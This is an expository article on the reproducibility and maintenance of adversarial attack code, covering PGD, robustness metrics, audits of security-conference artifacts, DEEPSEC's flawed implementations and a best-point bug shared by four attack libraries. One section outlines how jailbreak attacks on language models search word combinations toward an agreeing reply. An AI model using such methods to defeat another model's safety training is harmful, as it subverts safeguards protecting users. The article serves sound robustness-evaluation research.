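# Reproducibility and maintenance of adversarial attack tools in machine learning research

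## What an attack tool measures and what it means to reproduce one

In machine learning, an adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for inputs on which a trained model fails. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers have published many attacks, at first mostly against image classifiers and more recently against language models, and they use them to measure robustness. The harder it is to find a failure, the more robust the model appears to be. But researchers always run a particular implementation of the algorithm, so a published robustness figure is only as reliable as that code.

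The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and shifted its colour values by 0.007, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The change was invisible, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon" (reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

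Such a small change can work because an image contains so many numbers. Take a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output increases by εmn. Although ε is tiny, n is about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same calculation to apply to them. Random noise of the same size does little because its effects mostly cancel out.

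Researchers need attacks because random inputs can easily miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Computing the exact worst case is usually intractable. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist, but most of the methods either do not scale to large datasets or add a lot of computation, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025). For most models, the only option left is to attack the model and see what happens.

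### The optimisation problem and the general attack

Most attacks on image classifiers set out to solve the same problem. In the notation of Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, it is

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y_t;\, \theta)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here x is the original image, written as d numbers between 0 and 1, and δ is the perturbation, the change the attack adds. The model has parameters θ. The loss L is a score that falls as the model's prediction moves towards the wrong label y_t. If any wrong label will do, the attacker replaces y_t with the correct label and flips the sign of L. The first constraint, the perturbation budget, limits the size of δ to at most ε. Researchers measure that size with a norm, very often the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single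 number in the image. Under this norm, a budget of ε = 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. The second constraint keeps the result a valid image.

Pintor and colleagues described a general algorithm that covers gradient-based attacks. Most later disputes about faulty code concern one of its steps.

An attack can start from the original image, a randomly perturbed copy of it, or a picture from the target class. The choice matters because the loss has many local optima, and an attack that always starts from the same point may always end up in the same poor one.

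The attack then takes a gradient step. It computes the loss L with one forward pass through the model and the gradient with one backward pass. The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to change the loss fastest. The attack moves every pixel a small distance α, the step size, in the direction that lowers L.

The new point may break the constraints, so the third step is projection, which moves it to the nearest allowed point. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit after four steps, and the projection keeps it there. A pixel that started at 0.99 cannot go above 1, however large ε is.

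The attack repeats the last two steps for a set number of iterations. It should then return the best point from the whole path, because a later step can move away from a successful point found earlier. Several widely used libraries implemented this incorrectly in their versions of the most common attack.

That attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the field's basic instrument. Written for the problem above, its update is

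$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_i - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta_i,\, y_t;\, \theta))\big)$$

where Π is the projection. Goodfellow's panda needed only one such step, of full size ε. Mądry and colleagues took many small ones from random starting points, and for some images they restarted the attack 100,000 times to see whether a lucky start would find something much worse. It did not; the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They also conceded that isolated, much worse points might exist where such methods do not find them.

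An attack with 100 iterations and ten restarts needs about 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image. The number of passes an attack may use is its query budget, and comparing two attacks with different query budgets is unfair.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of tested inputs on which an attack succeeds. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, define it for a budget ε over a test set D. In slightly tidied notation, with x_adv for the altered input and f for the model's prediction:

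$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\neq y \;\text{ and }\; \|x_{\mathrm{adv}}-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and an attack then turns 400 of those 900 into errors. Robust accuracy is 50%. The formula gives a success rate of 50% too, because it counts the 100 images the model already got wrong as successes, even with no change to them. Some papers count only images that the model originally classified correctly, which gives a success rate of 400 out of 900, or 44%. Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies, so two papers can report different success rates for identical results.

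Both figures also depend on ε. An attack may do well at one budget and badly at another, so Cinà and colleagues prefer a curve of robust accuracy over a range of budgets. Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error instead of fixing a budget. Their papers tend to report a median perturbation size, which is not directly comparable with a success rate. Robust accuracy is also an average, so a figure of 90% doesn't show how small a perturbation might break the most vulnerable images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) aims to fill that gap.

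The accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. Mądry and colleagues reported that their model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against PGD. This showed that the model's true robust accuracy was at most 46% at the perturbation budget they tested.

### Why a bug can pass for good news

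A successful attack is easy to check, because anyone can feed the altered image to the model, see the wrong label, and measure how far the image is from the original. When an attack fails, the same high robust accuracy can result whether no adversarial example exists within the budget, the attack took too few steps, or its gradient had a sign error. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) say they built a library of reference implementations, against which people can check other versions of each attack, because a good benchmark result could otherwise reflect either a robust model or weak attack code.

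The person running an attack is often the one who proposed the defence, so a bug that makes the attack fail gives them the result they were hoping for. They therefore have less reason to look for it than most programmers, whose bugs make things worse for them. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how someone applied them.

Sabre, a defence that cleans up inputs before classifying them, was published at IEEE S&P 2024, one of the top computer security conferences. Its paper reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced this result to an error in the evaluation code. The code put the clean-up step inside a wrapper that replaces the gradient with a crude estimate, a technique meant for steps that have no usable gradient.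 Sabre's clean-up step did have one, so the wrapper weakened the attack by discarding it. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The code was revised three times in response, and each time a change of about one line broke the defence again.

The paper itself contained warning signs. It reported about 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn any picture into a plain grey square. On a speech dataset, the model was more accurate under attack (up to 95.7%) than without one (83.6%). Simple sanity checks exist for such results. For instance, a larger budget should give a higher attack success rate, and with a very large one the model should do no better than guessing. But Carlini and colleagues say that completely ineffective defences could pass every item on their checklist.

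Even a correctly implemented attack can overestimate a model's robustness. Some defences distort the model's gradients, deliberately or not, which sends PGD in unhelpful directions. Carlini and colleagues therefore call for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Off-the-shelf code can only be a starting point for these attacks.

### Four properties of published attack code

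Because so much depends on the code, it matters what people mean when they call it "reproducible". *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and sorted them into eight concerns that went under that word. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose badges many conferences attach to papers with good code, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). For attack code, it helps to distinguish four properties.

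Code is *reproducible* if others can get the paper's result using the original code and data. An attack is *replicable* if others reach the same finding with their own code or data. Code is *reusable* if others can apply it to models and data it was not written for, and *maintained* if someone keeps it correct and working as the software and models around it change.

An invented attack, DriftStep, shows how these can differ. Its paper reports that earlier attacks left a CIFAR-10 model with 55% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, and that DriftStep lowers this to 40%. The authors release their code, the model, and a container, which is a frozen copy of all the software the code needs. A second team runs the script and also gets 40%, so DriftStep is reproducible.

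A third team reimplements the attack from the paper's equations and gets 54%. They trace the difference to an error in the original code, which starts from a random point up to ε away from the image and then projects around that point instead of around the image. Its perturbations can therefore reach 2ε. DriftStep's advantage came from exceeding the perturbation budget, and the finding does not replicate. The second team could not have discovered the error by rerunning the script, although measuring the size of one finished perturbation might have revealed it. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point in a footnote that when bad code leads to false claims, its errors will carry through a reproducibility study.

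Then someone wants to try DriftStep on an ImageNet model. The code assumes 32-by-32-pixel images and ten classes, and it looks up one layer of the original network by name, so it has to be rewritten before it can be reused. Two years later, a new release of the machine-learning library drops a function that DriftStep calls. The author has changed jobs, and nobody answers bug reports. The container still prints 40%, but no current model will load inside it, and the code still contains the projection error.

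A study can also be replicable without being reproducible, as *SoK* (2025), a review of how computer security uses these terms, points out. For example, an attack with no released code may replicate well if its equations are clear.

There is some evidence on how often the first property occurs without the others. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, 2026) examined 97 artifacts (the code and data released with a paper) from two security conferences. Each had a badge certifying that independent evaluators had reproduced the paper's key claims. The team got 43 of them to run, working without the authors' help and generally stopping after an hour. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon) reports that only 23 took less than ten minutes of active effort, and that three artifacts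 that had worked for the evaluators were unusable four months later. These were security artifacts in general, not only attacks on models. The test was also lenient, since getting code to run is much easier than applying it to a model its authors never saw.

### Attacks on language models

Attacks on language models lack several of the fixed points described above. The attacker usually wants a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Because the input is text, the attacker can't change it by tiny amounts, as one can with a pixel's brightness. Gradients still help identify which words to swap, but the attacker has to search over combinations of words. The search usually targets a proxy for a successful jailbreak, such as a reply that begins with a phrase of agreement.

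There is also usually no perturbation budget (a limit on how much the attack may change the input), for reasons that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. Image attacks need this limit because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. But a model that should never give out certain instructions should refuse however the request is worded, so there is no original input to stay close to.

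Removing the bound on an image attack provides a sanity check, because an attack with an unlimited budget has to succeed unless the code is broken. Schwinn and colleagues point out that automated attacks on language models often fall well short of 100% success even with no limit on the input and no defence in place, so a failure there doesn't signal a bug. They cite work that reached nearly 100% by combining hand-written prompts with automated search, which suggests that earlier, lower figures reflected the weakness of the attacks more than the robustness of the models.

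Success is also harder to check when the target is a language model rather than a classifier. A classifier's output can be compared with the correct label, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. A person, a rule or, most often, another language model has to make that judgement, and different judges sometimes disagree. Rando and colleagues note that many implementations count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Errors in the code can therefore bias the measured success rate in either direction. An error that weakens the attack lowers the rate and makes the model look safer, while one that makes the judge too lenient raises it and makes the attack look stronger.

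Many of the most important models are available only through a company's interface, and the company may update them without notice. A team that runs the original code unchanged and gets a different number may be unable to tell whether the first result was wrong or the model has changed.

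## An audit of ten years of machine-learning papers at four security conferences

Reproducibility is the easiest of the four properties to test, since the test needs only the original code and data. Olszewski and colleagues at the University of Florida tested it on 744 machine-learning papers published between 2013 and 2022 at four leading computer security conferences: ACM CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security. About 60% of the papers came without code. Of the 298 that had it, 59 ran and gave roughly the published results, which is about a fifth of the papers with code and 8% of all the papers.

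A paper qualified for the audit if it trained a model on data and reported a new performance figure for it. The sample therefore includes a malware detector for PDF files, a password guesser and a tool that automates cookie consent, as well as papers that attack models. The published figures do not separate the attack papers from the rest, so attack code might be more or less reproducible than machine-learning security research as a whole.

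### How the audit worked

Two reviewers first read each paper and recorded whether it described its model and training, and whether the data and code were available. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a paper lacked a link, they searched for its title online and looked through the authors' websites. In one case, the only link to the code was in a Twitter thread.

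The team then tried to run the code it had found. One reviewer downloaded it, followed the instructions and, if it failed, spent at most an hour on set-up and debugging. If a paper came with training code but no trained model, the team trained one for up to ten hours, although some papers called for months of training. A result counted as reproduced if it came within 5% of the paper's figure. A second reviewer checked each outcome, and the team kept the most favourable one. The project took about eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing.

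An hour is short, and a user who knew the relevant library well or wrote to the authors for help would probably have got some of the failed code working. The cap on training time could also make sound code look wrong. But the audit was lenient in not checking whether the code was correct. It would have counted DriftStep, the invented attack that exceeded its own perturbation budget, as a success.

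### How much of the code ran

| Conference | Papers | With code | Did not run | Gave the claimed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 232 | 92 | 53 | 21 |
| ACM CCS | 236 | 96 | 53 | 19 |
| IEEE S&P | 124 | 61 | 30 | 11 |
| NDSS | 152 | 49 | 30 | 8 |
| All four | 744 | 298 | 166 | 59 |

Overall, 56% of the artifacts did not run. Just over two in five ran in some form, but only 28% worked without changes. The team could not compare many of those that ran with their papers, because about a fifth of all the artifacts lacked a necessary argument, file or output.

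Only 11 artifacts ran to the end and gave a different result from the paper, while 59 gave a matching one. The audit therefore gives little reason to think that authors often misreport what their code prints, although outsiders could not check this for most papers.

Without code, a second team has to work from the text, which is often incomplete too. Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network. The reviewers found that 312 of the 744 papers described them fully, 165 described them partially and 267 did not describe them at all. Separately, 168 of the papers did not describe their training procedure. About 36% relied on data that the authors had collected and not released, and nine in ten of those gave no reason for withholding it. In an attack paper, the corresponding details would be the step size, the number of iterations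 and the number of restarts. A team that has to guess them may build a much weaker attack than the original without noticing.

Still, a good description can be more useful than bad code. Olszewski and colleagues cite an earlier study by Edward Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 62% of them. The comparison is loose because Raff's papers came from a different field and a longer period, and reimplementing a paper takes more than an hour. But it suggests that a broken repository is weak evidence about whether the finding would replicate.

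### Why the code failed

The most common problem was with dependencies, the software by other people that a program needs to run. Many authors did not record which versions they had used, and the current versions no longer worked. TensorFlow 1, an early release of Google's machine-learning library, caused many of these problems. The standard Python installer had stopped offering it, but some repositories from as late as 2022 still required it, so the team had to build it from source. In a later study, the Florida group found a project whose code was in the style of Python 3 but which needed a package for Python 2.7, a version that is no longer supported.

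Other repositories were incomplete. Some code called functions from files that the authors had never uploaded, or loaded trained models that were missing. Only 17% of the artifacts included a trained model, and only 22% provided a fixed split between training and test data. Some code contained misspelled names or called functions that had been commented out. One repository had more than 70 files, no instructions, and a main file that was commented out. Another provided the functions, the data and an outline, but left the user to write the experiment.

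Some code ran but produced nothing that could be compared with the paper. Only 43% of the artifacts had output that matched the paper's claims. The rest often ran a small demonstration or were libraries. One paper claimed a gain in performance, but its experiment printed "DONE!" and saved no files. Olszewski and colleagues attribute this to the researchers' intent, which was to release a tool or a supplement to the paper rather than a repeatable experiment. For attack code, that is not always a fault. A clean library that other people can run on their own models may be more useful than a script that prints one table, even if the library has no output to compare with the paper.

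Hardware was a smaller obstacle. One well-documented repository came without data, and its collection scripts needed a $1,000 oscilloscope.

The cookie consent tool was released with the trained model, the data and the code for every step, and the audit team reproduced the results in under ten minutes. The team also repeated the work from the beginning, as Olszewski (2024) describes in the conference talk *Well, It Worked on My Computer*. Some of the websites in the original crawl no longer existed, so the team gathered less data and trained a slightly different model, which gave similar but not identical results. Even a careful release can't preserve the outside resources that the work depends on, and attacks on language models behind a company's interface have the same weakness.

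### Evaluation committees and their badges

Conferences have tried to fix this with artifact evaluation committees. Volunteers on these committees examine the code and data behind accepted papers and award badges, which appear on the paper or its web page. Two smaller security conferences, ACSAC and WiSec, set up committees in 2017. USENIX Security followed in 2020, ACM CCS in 2023, NDSS in 2024 and IEEE S&P in 2026, according to *The goals of artifact evaluation*, a blog post by someone who has served on these committees since 2021.

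There are usually three badges. As IEEE S&P defines them, "Available" means that the artifact is in permanent public storage. "Functional" means that it works as a reader of the paper would expect, and runs on machines other than the authors'. "Results Reproduced" means that the evaluators obtained the paper's main results themselves, within some tolerance. For this badge, authors may offer a scaled-down version of a long experiment. Authors choose which badges to apply for, so a missing badge does not mean that the artifact failed.

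The wording varies between organisations. The ACM also has a badge for reusable artifacts, meaning code whose documentation and structure make it easy to repurpose. Its badge for reproduced results requires only that another team used the authors' artifacts "in part". *SoK* points out that this is looser than the ACM's own definition of reproducibility.

Most submitted artifacts do well in evaluation. At USENIX Security in 2020, 38 of 40 passed. In 2022, after the conference had adopted three badges, authors submitted 114 artifacts, of which 107 earned the badge for availability, 98 for functionality and 65 for reproduced results.

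### Whether the committees made a difference

Olszewski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether papers became more likely to have available code starting in 2020, when the first of the four conferences introduced its committee. They compared the average yearly share of papers with available code in 2020 to 2022 with the average for the seven years before. Then they shuffled the data between the two periods 10,000 times and counted how often chance alone produced a bigger gap. This happened in 6.8% of the shuffles (p = 0.068), which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The team preferred a stricter threshold of 0.005.

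The paper says the team therefore accepted the null hypothesis of no difference. In his 2024 talk, Olszewski says instead that they failed to reject it, which is the better description because a result like this is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one.

The test had little chance of detecting an effect. Only USENIX Security had a committee between 2020 and 2022, so most of the papers in the "after" group came from conferences without one. The test also used very few data points. If the team shuffled ten yearly figures, as their description suggests, there are only 120 ways to choose which three years count as "after". Even if 2020, 2021 and 2022 had been the three best years by a wide margin, the usual way of counting would have given a p-value of 1 in 120, or about 0.008, which is still above the team's threshold of 0.005.

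A significant result would also have been hard to interpret. Code sharing was becoming more common anyway, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the committees' effect from that trend. The comparison also measured whether code was available, while much of a committee's work is checking that the code runs.

The audit has weaker evidence on that second point. Among the USENIX papers from 2020 to 2022, artifacts that had gone through evaluation seemed to work more often than those that had not, but the team had too few artifacts for a statistical test and called the observation anecdotal. Evaluation is also voluntary, and researchers who already have tidy, working code are presumably the most likely to volunteer, so the committee may have improved the artifacts or merely attracted good ones.

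In 2025, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues returned to the question with a better design in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*. They compared ACSAC and WiSec, the two conferences with the oldest committees, with two similar conferences that had none, AsiaCCS and EuroS&P. This time they covered all security topics. Of the 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023, 579 had artifacts, and about 35% of those artifacts ran. Only 78 papers, 3.9% of the total, had an artifact that both ran and was built to reproduce the paper's results.

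The 324 machine-learning papers in this sample provide a rough check on the first audit. About 36% had code, compared with 40% in the first audit, and 39% of that code ran with few or no changes, compared with 44%. The first audit's results were evidently not peculiar to the four top conferences, although this is not independent confirmation, because the same group did both studies with much the same method.

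The follow-up also found that, across the four conferences, the share of papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share whose code ran rose from under 1% to 21%.

At ACSAC, artifacts that had gone through committee evaluation were more likely to run than those that had not, by 7 to 54 percentage points (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ran from 18 points worse to 27 points better, so no effect was visible. Olszewski and colleagues think the evaluation procedures explain the difference. At ACSAC, evaluators and authors go back and forth for a month, and authors can fix the problems evaluators find. At WiSec, authors submitted a package once and the committee reported whether it worked.

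The data only weakly supports that explanation, though it is plausible and would give conferences a practice to copy. The two intervals overlap considerably, and a rough calculation from them puts the difference between the two effects at 26 points, give or take 33. WiSec is a small conference with few artifacts, so its committee may have helped even if the study couldn't show it. Authors also volunteered at both conferences, so self-selection remains a problem.

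### What a badge is worth later

A badge records that an artifact worked on the evaluators' machines during a few weeks before publication. Several teams have since tried to repeat the evaluators' results. Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 artifacts from USENIX Security 2022 and agreed with the committee's badges on 15. They disagreed on the other four, usually because a package had changed or the committee had used data that was not public. In a later study, they tried 22 artifacts from ACSAC and WiSec that had badges for reproduced results. About two-thirds ran, some after small repairs, and about a quarter did not. They also found a paper with all three badges whose public artifact produced only supplementary figures, and artifacts with availability badges whose links led to empty repositories.

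Mirkovic and colleagues studied 97 badged artifacts, of which 43 ran. The artifacts came from ACSAC and from PETS, a privacy conference, and dated from 2020 and a more recent year. About 12% had vanished or lacked essential parts. Of the remaining 85, 23 needed hardware or software that most researchers do not have readily available. The team tried the other 62 on ordinary machines, with help from web searches and AI chatbots, and 19 did not run within an hour. So a complete badged artifact with no special requirements has roughly a 70% chance of running for someone other than its creators. The first audit's figure for artifacts in general was just over two in five, though that included code with special requirements.

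Some of the artifacts disappeared because they were poorly archived. ACSAC, the conference with the best evidence for its committee, also had some of the worst archiving. It let authors host artifacts almost anywhere, including on personal websites and on a service meant for anonymous review. *The goals of artifact evaluation* reports that 16 of the 53 artifact links from ACSAC 2024 were already broken, compared with one of 380 from USENIX Security 2025.

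Code in permanent storage can still stop working. Olszewski and colleagues remark that authors have no real incentive to maintain code once a conference has accepted the paper. Grants end, and the student who wrote the code graduates. In the talk, Olszewski adds that most funding does not cover maintaining artifacts and that academic hiring seldom rewards it. In the follow-up's comparison of funders, about 29% of the artifacts from projects with funding from the US National Science Foundation ran, compared with 45% for the German research ministry. But the German figure is based on 20 artifacts, and the comparison does not consider either funder's rules, so it reveals little about what funders could change.

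*The goals of artifact evaluation* describes artifacts that passed every check in their instructions although the code was "a nightmare" and would be painful to reuse. It argues that the demand for exact reproduction uses up the limited effort authors can give. It also argues that evaluators, with limited time, have very little chance of spotting a bug that invalidates the findings. This second problem is more serious for attack code. DriftStep would earn the badge for reproduced results, because none of the three badges requires evaluators to measure the perturbations or to run the attack on a model whose robustness is already known.

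CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, instead dropped its badge for reproduced results in 2025 and asks authors to imagine a first-year graduate student in 2030 whose supervisor wants the artifact changed to do something new. In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) also argue that, although evaluation has made artifacts better and more available, it has not yet led researchers to build on each other's work.

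### What the conferences require now

The rules have changed a great deal since the first audit, mostly to make authors share their artifacts. USENIX introduced an open-science policy for its 2025 security conference, under which authors share artifacts by default. For 2026, it set an earlier deadline for sharing them so that reviewers can look at the code while they judge the paper. USENIX rejects papers whose authors withhold artifacts without a good reason. It also does not accept GitHub, which hosted 95% of the artifacts in the audit, as a permanent home. Checks that the code runs or reproduces the paper's results remain optional.

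ACM CCS adopted a similar policy in 2026. Under its *Call for Papers*, authors whose contribution depends on an implementation or experiment must supply the artifacts within three days of submission or explain why they cannot. Evaluation after acceptance is voluntary there too. NDSS and IEEE S&P have made the whole process optional, and for 2027 IEEE S&P still only "strongly encourages" authors to take part.

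Compulsory sharing has visibly increased the number of shared artifacts. *Security Conferences*, a web page that tallies badges, lists 142 artifacts for USENIX Security in 2024 and 394 in 2025, the first year of the policy. *ReproDB*, a database of evaluations at 13 security and systems conferences, also identifies open-science policies as the most effective way to get authors to participate. The other badges grew more slowly. Artifacts with a badge for functionality rose from 126 to 204, and those with one for reproduced results rose from 99 to 150. Most of the additional artifacts earned neither of these badges, and the share with the badge for reproduced results fell from 70% to 38%. More authors had their code tested than in 2024, but the tally does not adjust for growth in the number of accepted papers.

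These rules address the most common failure in the audit, the 60% of papers with no code. They do much less about the 56% of artifacts that did not run, and nothing about code that runs but is wrong. People who reimplement a method from scratch are in the best position to find that last kind of error, and in 2026 USENIX Security invited them to submit replication papers, including ones that refute earlier results. USENIX has dropped the category for 2027, so a team that rebuilt DriftStep and found its error would have to publish the result elsewhere.

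## When a library's version of an attack is wrong: DEEPSEC, PGD and APGD

A bug in one paper's attack code distorts that paper's results, but the same bug in a shared library or a platform for comparing defences can distort the results of everyone who uses it. *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji et al., 2019), published at IEEE S&P, is one such platform. It rewrote 16 attacks and 13 defences to fit a single interface so that researchers could compare them on the same data.

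The software first trained undefended models on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It ran every attack on those models and saved the altered images. Then it trained the defended models, tested them on the saved images and counted their mistakes. This reduced the amount of computation, because each attack ran once instead of once for each of the 13 defences.

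### Carlini's criticisms of DEEPSEC

It also meant that no attack was ever run on a defended model. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) lists this as the first of five objections, which Carlini presented as a poster at the same conference. An attack searches for an adversarial example that fools a particular model. Training a defence changes the model, so an old example may stop working even though an equally small change to the input in a different direction would still succeed. DEEPSEC therefore measured whether examples that fooled the undefended model also fooled the defended one. Ling and colleagues had described their test as "white-box", which means that the attacker can use the model's parameters and gradients. Carlini replied that even an attack that makes no allowance for the defence has to run on the defended model to count as white-box.

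His second objection was that the code was wrong. On MNIST, at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, Goodfellow's one-step attack. Carlini wrote his own version, ran it on DEEPSEC's model and got 66%. He also ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times, and its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. His own result is almost five standard deviations above that average, so chance cannot explain the gap.

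For JSMA, an attack that changes a small share of the pixels, DEEPSEC reported a 76% success rate, while the version in the CleverHans library reached 95%. DEEPSEC's PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time, while Mądry and colleagues had reported 100%. The PGD comparison is weaker evidence because Mądry's group used a different network.

DEEPSEC also implemented one of the defences incorrectly. PGD adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples that PGD generates throughout training. Mądry's recipe uses only adversarial examples, a large network and 83 passes through the data. DEEPSEC mixed in unaltered images, used a small network and stopped after 20 passes. It then ranked this defence below a simpler form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results. The faulty training made one of the best defences look worse than it was, even though DEEPSEC's faulty attacks made defences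 in general look better.

Carlini studied four of the attacks and this one defence, and found at least one significant flaw in each. These findings don't establish whether the other 12 attacks and 12 defences are flawed, but they are a poor record for a platform built to compare attacks and defences.

The third objection was that DEEPSEC scored each defence by its average success against all the attacks, although a real attacker can pick the attack that works best. If nine attacks always fail against a defence and a tenth always succeeds, the defence averages 90% robustness, but an attacker who uses the tenth will always succeed. DEEPSEC's averages also mixed attacks that measure perturbations in different ways, although a defence may be designed for only one of these measures. The PGD defence, for instance, was meant only for ℓ∞ perturbations below about 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

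Fourth, Carlini found mistakes in the statistics. Ling and colleagues gave no error bars, and with a standard deviation of nearly seven points, many of the differences between attacks could be noise. Some comparisons also used different sets of images. LLC takes a single step towards the class that the model considers least likely. ILLC is much stronger because it takes many small steps towards that class. Against the PGD defence, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and only 16.3% for ILLC. But the first figure came from the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, and the second from all 1,000. LLC fooled the defended model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

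On MNIST, DEEPSEC's attacker did worse with a perturbation budget of 0.6 than with one of 0.2. A larger budget should only help the attacker, so this result alone should have raised suspicion.

Carlini's last objection was to the conclusion by Ling and colleagues that all the defences were "more or less" effective. He said most of them had no robustness against the best attacks known at the time. He advised readers to disregard the main result tables except as evidence about whether adversarial examples transfer between models. He also advised anyone who rewrites an attack to compare the new version with an existing one. CleverHans already had correct versions of everything he had examined, but the DEEPSEC team had not compared its code with them.

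### What happened to the DEEPSEC code

Ling and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. On its project page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, NESA, the laboratory behind the platform, invites users to report bugs and contribute better implementations. The front page of the code repository has the same invitation and a note that the team has reorganised the code to make it more readable and adaptable, but it doesn't mention the critique or give corrected results.

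According to the *DEEPSEC* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code last changed on 21 May 2019, a few days after the critique appeared. The repository still had 15 open issues in 2024. Sabre, the defence that Carlini broke by changing one line, at least received a code revision after he criticised it. DEEPSEC remains available in a form that Carlini says nobody should use to evaluate defences, and the repository carries no warning for newcomers.

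### An error that four libraries shared

Comparing a new implementation with an existing one can't expose an error that both share. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues, including Carlini, found the same error in the PGD implementations of the four most-used Python attack libraries. One of these was CleverHans, which Carlini had recommended for checking DEEPSEC.

The libraries returned the image from PGD's last step, even if the model classified that image correctly and had misclassified an earlier one, so they discarded some successful attacks.

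As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose PGD runs for five steps on a picture of a cat. The margin is the model's score for "cat" minus its highest score for any other class. The picture is an adversarial example whenever the margin is negative.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

At step 3, the model stops classifying the picture as a cat. The fourth step overshoots, as fixed-size steps often do when the loss is bumpy, and the fifth doesn't fully correct it. The library returns the fifth picture, which the model classifies as a cat, so the evaluation counts the attack as a failure.

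In another invented example, a researcher attacks 100 images. The model misclassifies 60 of them at the last step and another 12 only at earlier steps. The library counts only the last step, so it reports a success rate of 60% and a robust accuracy of 40%, and the researcher never sees the other 12 successes. The attack found adversarial examples for 72 images, so the robust accuracy should be 28%.

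The fix is to keep a copy of the best image found so far and return that. This adds very little computation, because PGD already runs the model at each step to compute the loss, and only the final image needs an extra forward pass. As Pintor and colleagues suggest, a researcher can also do this without changing the attack's code, by wrapping the attack in a function that tracks every image tried.

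The affected versions were CleverHans 4.0.0, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. In CleverHans and ART, the error was in the code for each of three machine-learning frameworks. Pintor and colleagues thought earlier versions most likely had it too, and called for retesting the defences that had been evaluated with any of these versions. Together the four projects had about 12,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of how many people might be affected.

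In a 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues still described returning the best image as an improvement over many existing libraries, but did not name them. Users of a library's PGD can check the installed version by recording the model's prediction at every step and comparing these predictions with the result the library returns.

The effect of the error depends on the model. Pintor and colleagues tested 100 images per model and found no discarded successes on an undefended network or on one with sound adversarial training. They found them on 23% of images for k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the loss change abruptly by switching off all but the strongest signals in each layer, and on 33% for a defence that transforms each image at random. For MalConv, a malware detector, the figure was 12%.

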